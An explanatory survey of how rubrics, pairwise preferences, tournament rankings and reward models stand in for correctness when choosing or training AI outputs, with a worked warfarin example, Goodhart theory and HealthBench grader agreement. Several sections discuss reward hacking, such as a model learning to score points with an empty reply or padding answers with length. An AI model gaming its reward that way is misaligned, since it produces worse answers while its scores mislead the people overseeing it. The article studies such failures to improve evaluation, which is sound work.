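# Rubrics, tournament rankings, pairwise preferences and proxy scores as stand-ins for correctness

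## What stands in for correctness, and how each stand-in is built

People who build or use AI systems often have to choose between outputs without an answer key. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compare a final number with the key or run tests, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits training on such checks with much of the recent progress of language models. Medical advice, research proposals and long reports cannot be checked this way. The person choosing wants correctness, usefulness or some mix of the two (the target quality), but cannot measure it when making the choice and so measures a proxy instead. Four proxies are common: rubrics, pairwise preferences, tournament rankings built from those preferences, and proxy scores, which give each output one number without written criteria. A proxy's validity is how well it measures the target quality for a given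 use.

In an invented case, a man of 68 who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can have ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot drafts three answers, which all advise against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. Answer A is long. It covers the risk, suggests paracetamol and lists the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. Answer B is shorter and warmer, covers the risk and paracetamol, and recommends ice and rest. Answer C covers only the risk and paracetamol, in three sentences. A doctor might defend any of them. The scores and votes below are also invented, but developers do use the formulas.

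### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with weights. A grader, who may be a person or a language model, decides whether an output meets each criterion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the device to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces everything to yes/no propositions. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, is atomic, and so is this rubric for the warfarin question:

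| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about bleeding | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| A safer painkiller by name | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 0.7 | yes | no | no |
| No advice to change the warfarin dose | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Relief without drugs | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | 3.6 in all | **0.92** | **0.81** | **0.72** |

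The weights follow Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who labelled criteria Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall and set the labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the error. The score is a normalised weighted sum, in which w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

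Answer A gets 3.3 of the 3.6 points and ranks first. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Because the score is a sum, meeting some criteria can make up for missing others. For example, an answer that left out the bleeding risk but met every other criterion would tie with C.

Rubrics penalize errors in different ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives each penalty criterion a negative weight, divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses negative weights, but it gives an answer points for every penalty it avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. An empty reply contains no bad advice about the dose, so it gets 0.9 of 3.6 points, or 0.25, under the second formula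 and zero under the first. The choice of formula doesn't change the order of A, B and C, but it matters more when a system is trained on the score, because the system can learn to get points by giving an empty reply.

The designer also has to decide how many criteria the grader sees at once. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, sends each criterion to the grading model in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on the next. Its graders can also use ordered scales or unordered categories, and can decline to give a verdict when the text does not allow one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the opposite arrangement, which they call implicit aggregation. A judge model receives the whole list of criteria with its labels and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The designer then doesn't have to tune weights, but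 has no record of the verdict on each criterion.

### Pairwise preferences

For a pairwise preference, a judge compares two outputs and decides which is better, so nobody has to write down what matters, as a rubric requires. Model judges tend to favour the answer in a certain position, so Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. They keep the verdict if the two runs agree and choose at random if they do not.

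Suppose ten judges compare each pair of answers to the warfarin question. Nine of the ten prefer B to A, mostly because A is so long. C beats A by six votes to four, and beats B by six to four as well. The Bradley–Terry model turns votes like these into a scale. It assigns each item a hidden strength θ and sets the chance that item i beats item j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 1 in strength raises that chance to 73%. An analyst fits the model by finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. When every pair has met equally often, this ranks the candidates by total votes won. B won 13 of its 20 votes, C won 12 and A won 5, so B comes first.

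The fitted strengths give B a 54% chance against C, although C won six of their ten direct comparisons. Each answer gets a single strength fitted to all thirty votes, so B's 9–1 win over A raises B's strength. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) names two assumptions behind the formula, that only differences in strength matter and that preferences are transitive, and says real preferences violate both. Model judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines this problem.

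### Tournament rankings

A tournament needs a rule for who meets whom and a rule for turning results into an order. The best-known rule for the order is the Elo rating, a running estimate of strength that takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor. Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), in *Tournament design*, give its two steps. Before a match each player has an expected score; after it, the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

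expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected score)

In an Elo update, the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K limits how far one match can move a rating, and 400 is the usual scaling constant. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 0.64, which means about a 64% chance of winning. With K at 32, that player gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a loss.

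The expected score is the Bradley–Terry probability with strengths expressed in different units. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts a strength by multiplying it by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding 1500. On that scale, where only differences between ratings matter, the warfarin answers average 1500, with B at 1576, C at 1551 and A at 1373.

A running Elo rating depends on the order of the matches, while a Bradley–Terry fit does not. If two players start at 1500 and each beats the other once, with K at 32, the winner of the last match finishes on 1501.5 and the other on 1498.5. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but makes little sense for answers or fixed models. *SciArena* (2025), an evaluation platform for questions about scientific literature, therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to all comparisons at once, a practice it took from Chatbot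 Arena, the public site on which users vote between answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes the same procedure at Chatbot Arena, with a final rescaling to Elo-like numbers. Many "Elo" leaderboards for AI models actually use this method.

Devriesere and colleagues distinguish three basic formats for deciding who meets whom. In a round-robin, every entrant meets every other, which takes n(n−1)/2 matches for n entrants. In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out, and one entrant remains after n−1 matches. A Swiss tournament eliminates nobody and runs for a fixed number of rounds, fewer than a round-robin would need, pairing entrants with similar records so far. Ties in a Swiss tournament often go to the player whose opponents did better, a rule known as Buchholz.

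If the ten judges decide each match by majority, C wins a knockout among the three answers regardless of the draw, because it beats both rivals. B is eliminated even though it leads on the Bradley–Terry scale. A round-robin ranks C first if it counts matches won, but B first if it counts votes.

A knockout is riskier when a single judge decides each match, because the draw alone can then change the likely winner. With the same odds as before, C beats either rival 60% of the time and B beats A 90% of the time. If C sits out the opening match and meets the winner, C takes the tournament 60% of the time. If B sits out instead, C has to win twice and its chance falls to 36%, while B's rises to 60%.

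Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the usual remedy, seeding, in *ArenaRL*. They had a language model write eight answers to each training task, ranked the answers by tournament, and trained the model on the ranks. To seed the tournament, they compared each answer with a reference answer that the model wrote with random sampling switched off, then kept the strongest answers apart in the early rounds. After training the model on travel-planning tasks, they measured how often two judge models preferred its output to a baseline.

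| Format | Matches for 8 answers | Mean win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Comparison with the reference answer only | 7 | 27.8% |

The model had already been fine-tuned on worked examples of such tasks, and its win rate before tournament training was 16.4%, so every format helped. The order among the formats is less certain, because the test set had 250 tasks and a win rate near 30% on that many tasks has a standard error of roughly three points. It is still useful to know that the seeded knockout nearly matched the full round-robin with half the computation.

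### Reward models and simpler scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its developers collect preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and adjust the model until the following loss is small on average:

loss = ln(1 + e^(score of rejected − score of chosen))

The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two tie, and 1.31 when the chosen answer scores one point lower. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the reward model's score in place of the hidden strength, as *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The practical gain over a leaderboard is large, because a leaderboard can rate only entrants that have already been compared, while a reward model computes a score from the text and can rate an answer that no judge has ever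 compared with another.

Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the correct order, so the absolute values of its scores are arbitrary.

Suppose a general-purpose reward model gives the warfarin answers 2.1 (A), 1.6 (B) and 0.4 (C). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores imply a 62% chance that a judge would prefer A to B, but nine of the ten actual judges preferred B. The model learned from other people's votes on other questions. It may also have learned to favor longer answers, and A is the longest. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting.

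The rubric and the reward model select A, the Bradley–Terry fit selects B, and the knockout selects C. The overlap on A is weak support for it. With four stand-ins and only three answers, at least two had to select the same one, and the rubric rewards A's list of warning signs while the reward model may reward its length.

Some scores need no training. Self-consistency measures agreement by having the model answer the same question several times and returning the most common final answer. It suits questions with short answers. All three warfarin drafts reach the same conclusion, so agreement cannot separate them. A model judge can also rate an answer from 0 to 100, or state its confidence in a verdict. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares ways of obtaining this confidence. When asked directly for the probability that one answer beats the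 other, the judge was off by 0.12 on average. The probabilities the model assigned internally to the words of its verdict were off by 0.27.

### Three uses of a proxy

People use these proxies to rank systems, pick one output, and supply the reward in training. A proxy that does well at one of these tasks can do badly at another, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

A ranking of systems pools verdicts over many prompts, which averages out random error. If one system gives the better answer to every prompt, and a judge recognises the better answer only 55% of the time, that system wins about 550 of 1,000 verdicts, give or take 16, which is a clear lead. Adding more prompts does not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

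In best-of-n selection, a system generates n outputs to one prompt and keeps only the one that the proxy scores highest. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 as the judge, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four candidate answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data. Keeping the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice, even though the correlation across all answers was 0.47, which many teams would accept as a sign that the judge is safe to use. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

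Most of the agreement between the judge and the reference came from differences between prompts. Some questions get good answers from every system and others get poor ones, and these differences made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. They raise the correlation but don't help choose among answers to the same question. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct values, so two-thirds of pairs tied. With ties counted as coin flips, the judge agreed with the reference on 55% of pairs, about the same as the imaginary judge above.

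The form of the question caused part of the problem. When Landesberg showed the same judge two answers together and asked which was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% of 7,000 pairs, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21% to 61%. That rise somewhat overstates the improvement, because 500 pairs set an ordinary answer against a deliberately bad one. The reference scores are also a proxy, so the experiment measures how well one stand-in reproduces the choices made using another.

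Guan and Du worked mainly with competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and chess, so they could check results against real answers. They tested four ways of selecting from eight candidates per problem: self-consistency, a reward model, a count of yes/no approvals from several specialised model graders, and a knockout in which the same graders voted on each match. The knockout did best in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. This favours comparing candidates over scoring each one separately, at least where a right answer exists.

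Training depends on the proxy more than any other use does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model near its starting point. Gunjal and colleagues used a method called GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. In GRPO, the update depends on each score's distance from the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The rubric scores of the warfarin answers, 0.92, 0.81 and 0.72, become +1.28, −0.12 and −1.16. If the scores had been 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, they would have become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so differences about a tenth as large would have produced nearly the same update.

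Zhang and colleagues argue that that division becomes a problem as a model improves, because its answers grow alike, their scores bunch together, and the formula magnifies whatever noise separates them. They therefore argue for ranking the answers by tournament and using the ranks as the reward, with 1 for first place, 0 for last, and even steps between. Ranking does not remove the noise, because a judge can also misorder two near-identical answers, but judges seem to be better at comparing answers than at scoring them.

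Even a flawless ordering does not guarantee a good training reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n selection but can do worse in training than a less accurate one. Selection uses only the order of the scores, while training also responds to the distances between them. Malik and colleagues found a related limit: scores on their reward model benchmark correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection, but in reinforcement learning the best choice of reward model also depended on the set-up. Performance could drop sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained.

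### Three tests of validity

The most common test of a proxy is how often it agrees with experts. Physicians grade the same answers as the model grader, or compare the same pairs as the model judge, and researchers count how often the two agree. That count means little unless researchers also measure how often the experts agree with each other, because a grader can hardly agree with a panel more than the panel's members agree among themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

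Four statistics recur in such studies:

- Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level; two model graders that Rao and Callison-Burch set to mark research reports agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, which gave a kappa of only 0.53.
- Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can treat a near miss on a graded scale as milder than a wide one.
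- Macro F1 scores a grader separately on "met" and "not met", balancing false alarms against misses in each, and averages the two; in the HealthBench data, where 77% of verdicts are "met", a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time and have a macro F1 of about 0.44, against 0.709 for the model GPT-4.1.
- Rank correlation, in Spearman's or Kendall's version, compares two orderings and runs from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed; between the rubric's order of the warfarin answers (A, B, C) and the Bradley–Terry order (B, C, A), Kendall's version gives −0.33.

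Measurement theorists call this kind of agreement convergent validity, meaning that two instruments give similar readings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds that research on model judges has concentrated on convergent validity and on face validity, or whether a measure looks plausible. Construct validity, or whether the instrument measures what it claims to, has had much less attention. Experts can share a blind spot with the grader, and both may give higher ratings to a confident tone.

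A harder test is whether the proxy still tracks quality when someone optimises for it. Agreement studies usually examine answers that nobody wrote with the proxy in mind. A developer who keeps the top scorer from 300 drafts instead of three, or who trains a model on the score for weeks, will get answers unlike any in the study. The strength of this optimisation is called optimisation pressure, and researchers measure it by the number of drafts, n, or by how far the trained model has moved from its starting point. The test is to increase the pressure and track a separate, better measure of quality. If the proxy score keeps rising while that measure stalls or falls, the system is reward hacking. For the warfarin rubric, physicians would judge whether the top-scoring draft of 300 is better than the top-scoring draft of three, or only contains more of the phrases that satisfy the grader.

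The remaining test is the match with later outcomes, which comes closest to what the selector wanted. For the patient, the outcomes are whether he avoided ibuprofen, whether his knee improved and whether he bled. For a research proposal, the outcome is whether the experiment worked. Outcomes arrive late and depend on much besides the answer. The patient also received only one answer, so nobody will learn how he would have fared with the other two unless the developer randomly assigned different answers to similar patients.

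## What theory says about selecting on an imperfect measure

Selecting on an imperfect measure often improves quality, and mathematics shows some of the conditions under which it stops doing so. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower remark about monetary policy in 1975.

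### Selection when quality and error are normal

Let P be a draft's proxy score and Q its quality, both in standard deviations from the average over all the drafts a system might write for the same prompt. If P and Q are jointly Gaussian with correlation r, quality splits into a part that follows the score and a part unrelated to it:

Q = r × P + √(1 − r²) × E

Here E has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of P. Choosing the draft with the highest P does nothing to E, which still averages zero among the winners. That leaves

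expected quality of the best of n = r × mₙ

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For r = 0.6:

| Drafts (n) | Winner's expected score (mₙ) | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Under these assumptions, selection improves average quality whenever r is above zero, but with diminishing returns. The first ten drafts bring a gain of 0.92 standard deviations, and the next 990 add about one more. A selector who could see quality directly would need only 24 drafts to match the gain from selecting among 1,000 with the imperfect measure. On any single prompt, the winner can still be worse than an average draft, which happens about one time in seven with ten drafts and about one time in a hundred with 1,000.

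Perfect selection would yield a gain of mₙ, so r is also the share of the possible gain that the proxy captures. The relevant r is the correlation among drafts for the same prompt. In Landesberg's test of GPT-5, it was 0.27, roughly in line with the judge's 21% share of the possible gain.

The winner is usually less good than its score suggests, a pattern that statisticians call regression to the mean. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) analyse a proxy equal to quality plus independent noise. On average, the share of a lead in the score that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. If score and quality have a correlation of r = 0.6, that share is r², or 0.36, so a draft that scores ten points above average is on average only 3.6 points better, and noise accounts for the other 6.4. *Embedded Agency*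 (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Shrinking every score towards the average improves the forecast but doesn't change the winner, unless some scores are noisier than others. For example, a leaderboard entrant with 30 votes needs more shrinking than one with 3,000, and could lose first place.

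The correlation between score and quality is also weaker among the top scorers, because their scores differ so little. If it is 0.6 over all drafts, it is 0.29 within the top tenth by score and 0.23 within the top hundredth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it the benign case when the correlation at the top tends to zero while average quality keeps rising. They prove that this holds even when the error depends on quality, provided that both are normally distributed and quality varies more than the error. A weak correlation among the best-scoring answers therefore doesn't by itself show that selection did any harm.

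A fall in quality needs some further cause. Gao and colleagues concluded this from experiments in which a stand-in for true quality rose with the proxy and later fell. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a similar Gaussian model, that the number of comparisons behind the proxy can cap the gain even when quality doesn't fall.

The derivation's weak point for real graders is that researchers measure r on ordinary drafts. A score 3.24 standard deviations above average turns up about once in 1,700 drafts. A validation set of 500 will probably contain none that high, so nobody will have checked whether the straight-line relation still holds at such scores.

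### Heavy-tailed error

Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so the largest error in a sample can be far larger than all the others. Suppose a bug makes a grader give an absurdly high score to one draft in 10,000, whatever its quality. Among ten drafts, the bug hardly ever matters. Among 100,000, about ten drafts will get such scores, and one of them will be selected. Its expected quality will be that of a draft picked at random, so the gain from selecting among fewer drafts is lost.

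El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a smoother version. In their model, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of quality and follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the options above it rises at first, then falls back to the average of all options. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, and large power-law errors tend to overshoot by a margin proportional to their size. Near the top, the higher scores therefore belong to the poorer options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, whereas with normal error a correlation of 0.6 was enough to justify 1,000 drafts.

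The effect of selection also depends on whether quality has a heavy tail. If its tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes more reliable among the highest scores. If the error's tail is much heavier, selecting harder eventually does harm, but perhaps only when selection is extreme. In one numerical example, the harm appeared only when selection reached about one option in four million, a level no agreement study would sample.

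The penalty that keeps a model near its starting point in training is usually on its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers and measured in nats. Best-of-n selection has a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 drafts.

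Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty gives no protection against heavy-tailed error. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, which makes the average score 1.5. The starting model then scores above 1,000 once in a billion replies. A trained model that did so once in a thousand replies would double the average score, at a divergence of 0.013 nats from the starting model. Scoring above a million once in a million replies would also double the average, at a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with the same average and spread, doubling the average would take 1.5 nats. In the first heavy-tailed case, 99.9% of replies stay as they were, so average quality hardly changes. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues show that loosening the penalty raises quality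 without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model were close to normal. On random strings, the smaller model's scores were also close to normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A direct search for extreme scores found only strings so improbable that using the best one in 1% of replies would require 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only two models and a tiny part of all possible texts, and one can only guess from the distribution of the scores how the errors are distributed.

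A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, so this danger applies mainly to unbounded scores such as those of reward models. Rubric scores have a different limit, which is that once several drafts meet every criterion, the rubric cannot distinguish between them and generating more drafts does not help.

### Error that depends on the answer

Selection can lower the expected quality of the result only if the measure's error depends on the draft. If the error is independent of the draft, a good draft is always at least as likely to win as a poor one, so at worst the effort of selecting is wasted and the winner is no better than average in expectation.

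Kwa and colleagues mention a case in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers and noisy for middling ones. Suppose quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of answers within one standard deviation of the average include a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The overall correlation between score and quality is 0.52. Accepting every answer that scores above 1 passes about 37% of them, with an average quality of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 passes about 5%, with an average quality of 0.34, because nearly all of them are middling answers with large positive errors. Average quality falls even though the errors are not heavy-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

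El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which tighter selection lowers the average quality of the selected options without limit. The measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but it has a heavier tail for worse options. They also simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift towards whatever the system shows them. The measure of satisfaction overstated users' resistance to this drift by a factor of ten. Over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting reached a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the setting with the highest measured satisfaction reached 986. This is a toy model, and they say that it should not count as compelling evidence about real systems.

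### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways in which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal into four kinds. The examples in this table apply them to the choice of an answer:

| Effect | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection picks up noise along with quality | The winner of 300 drafts had a lucky grade |
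| Extremal | The top scores lie where the usual relation no longer holds | Longer answers were better up to one page, and the winner runs to five |
| Causal | The optimiser changes the score by a route that bypasses quality | Informative answers tend to be long, so training adds length without information |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal acts on the measure | A company tunes its model to a rubric that it knows buyers will use |

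The Gaussian derivation describes the regressional effect. Heavy-tailed independent error is also a case of this effect, although Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the effect assumes normal noise. They consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal effects are of two kinds. A measure may rest on a simplification that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, like a straight line through a short stretch of a curve. Or the relation between the measure and its target may change beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. In the warfarin example from the previous section, an answer that lists three signs of bleeding is better than one that lists none, but a list of forty could bury the sign that matters. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and says the latter are harder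 to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

Outputs made to exploit the measure fall under the causal heading when the person using the measure also intervenes on it, and under the adversarial heading when a second party does so for its own ends. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking skills raises their marks on two tests, but the marks become a weaker measure of anything else the tests had in common. If the teacher simply alters the marks, they provide no information. Both effects are causal. As an adversarial example, Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story, possibly a legend, of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them.

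*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional effects hardly seem to be what the original law was about. The categories are also hard to tell apart using data. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to extremal effects, and did not expect adversarial ones from models as weak as theirs. Kwa and colleagues think error that depends on quality is the most likely explanation, but they leave open that the reward models in those experiments had heavy-tailed error. A curve that rises and then falls is compatible with either account.

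### When a proxy is safe under any optimisation

The results so far concern particular distributions of error. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that would be safe whatever path the optimiser took. A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its actions. A proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher average proxy reward and the other has the higher average true reward. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher average proxy reward never lowers the average true reward.

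Hardly any proxy meets this condition. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for selection. The requirement is this strict because policies can randomize between answers. Suppose three possible answers have true quality 0, 5 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 8 and 10, which puts them in the right order. A model that always gives the middle answer averages 8 on the proxy and 5 in true quality. A model that gives the best answer 65% of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 6.5 on both. Training that moved a model from the second policy to the first would raise the proxy and lower quality. To rule out every such pair, the proxy would have to match the relative sizes of the gaps between answers as well as their order,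 which here means scoring the middle answer exactly halfway between the other two.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness. It does not cover finite lists of policies, and for those Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist. Best-of-n selection chooses from a finite list, so the proxy only has to put the candidates in the right order.

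Even on a finite list, small omissions can do damage. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic then scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms. The same can happen with a rubric. Suppose the weights in the warfarin rubric were exactly right, but its designer dropped the lightest criterion, relief without drugs, worth 0.3. An answer that met only the bleeding-risk criterion would score 1.0. An answer that missed the bleeding risk but met the warfarin-dose criterion and suggested ice would score 0.9, although the full rubric would give it 1.2. Omissions do more damage when criteria compete for limited space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), cited by Skalse and colleagues, showed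 that under conditions like these, optimising a proxy that leaves out relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

These results show that an optimiser can raise proxy reward while lowering true reward, but not how likely it is to do so. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts pairs of policies whose true rewards barely differ, and it treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as evidence of hackability even if no optimiser would find it. Their proofs also assume a finite environment. They recommend using learned rewards to train a system in a controlled setting, then validating the result before release.

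*Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a more forgiving idea. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of the starting model, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the formal condition, in which J is average true reward:

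J(policy that maximises the proxy) < J(starting policy)

This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but checking it takes a measure of true reward after optimisation.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers encountered the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure that a trial uses in place of an outcome such as death. A surrogate can predict the outcome very well in untreated patients and still mislead researchers about a treatment's effect on that outcome.

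The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is the standard example. Among people who had survived a heart attack, those with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. CAST tested whether this saved lives, randomising only patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate measure, irregular beats, but more than doubled the death rate. Irregular beats had predicted death because a damaged heart causes both. Suppressing the beats did not repair the heart, and the drugs could set off fatal rhythms. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal effect.

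In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that a correlation alone cannot satisfy. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition is that, once one knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

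CAST's drugs fail this badly, since patients on them had fewer irregular beats and more deaths.

For a grader, the treatment is optimisation, and the condition is that answers with the same score must be equally good on average, whether or not anyone optimised for the score. Best-of-n selection meets this condition when the drafts are independent, because picking a draft by its score doesn't change the draft. A developer can therefore learn how good best-of-1,000 answers will be by collecting enough ordinary drafts with very high scores and having experts assess them. Training, however, changes how the model writes, so an answer that scores 0.9 after training may be worse than one that scored 0.9 before. Experts have to assess answers from the trained model, because no amount of data from the starting model can rule this out.

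A finite trial also can't prove Prentice's condition, because it can at most fail to find a difference. A surrogate that is valid for one drug may not be valid for a drug that works in another way. Similarly, if a grader remained reliable during one training run, that is only weak evidence that it will be reliable with a different model or training method.

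## How well rubric grades agree with expert judgement

A rubric grade can mislead because the grader misjudges whether an answer meets a criterion, or because the answer meets every criterion but is still poor. Most studies that compare model graders with experts can detect only the first problem, because the experts apply the same criteria as the grader and aren't asked to judge the answer as a whole.

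### HealthBench and its grader

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports that the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, about ten for each of its 5,000 conversations, came from 262 physicians in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people who were trying to make a model fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the reply.

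Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points and concerns accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication or instruction following. GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible, and a model's score is its average over all conversations.

OpenAI then compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. The comparison covered 34 criteria that recur across conversations, such as those on emergency referrals and hedging, but not the thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 falls within the range for physicians compared with each other, 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, as Borgohain and Mariathas note. On these criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would have.

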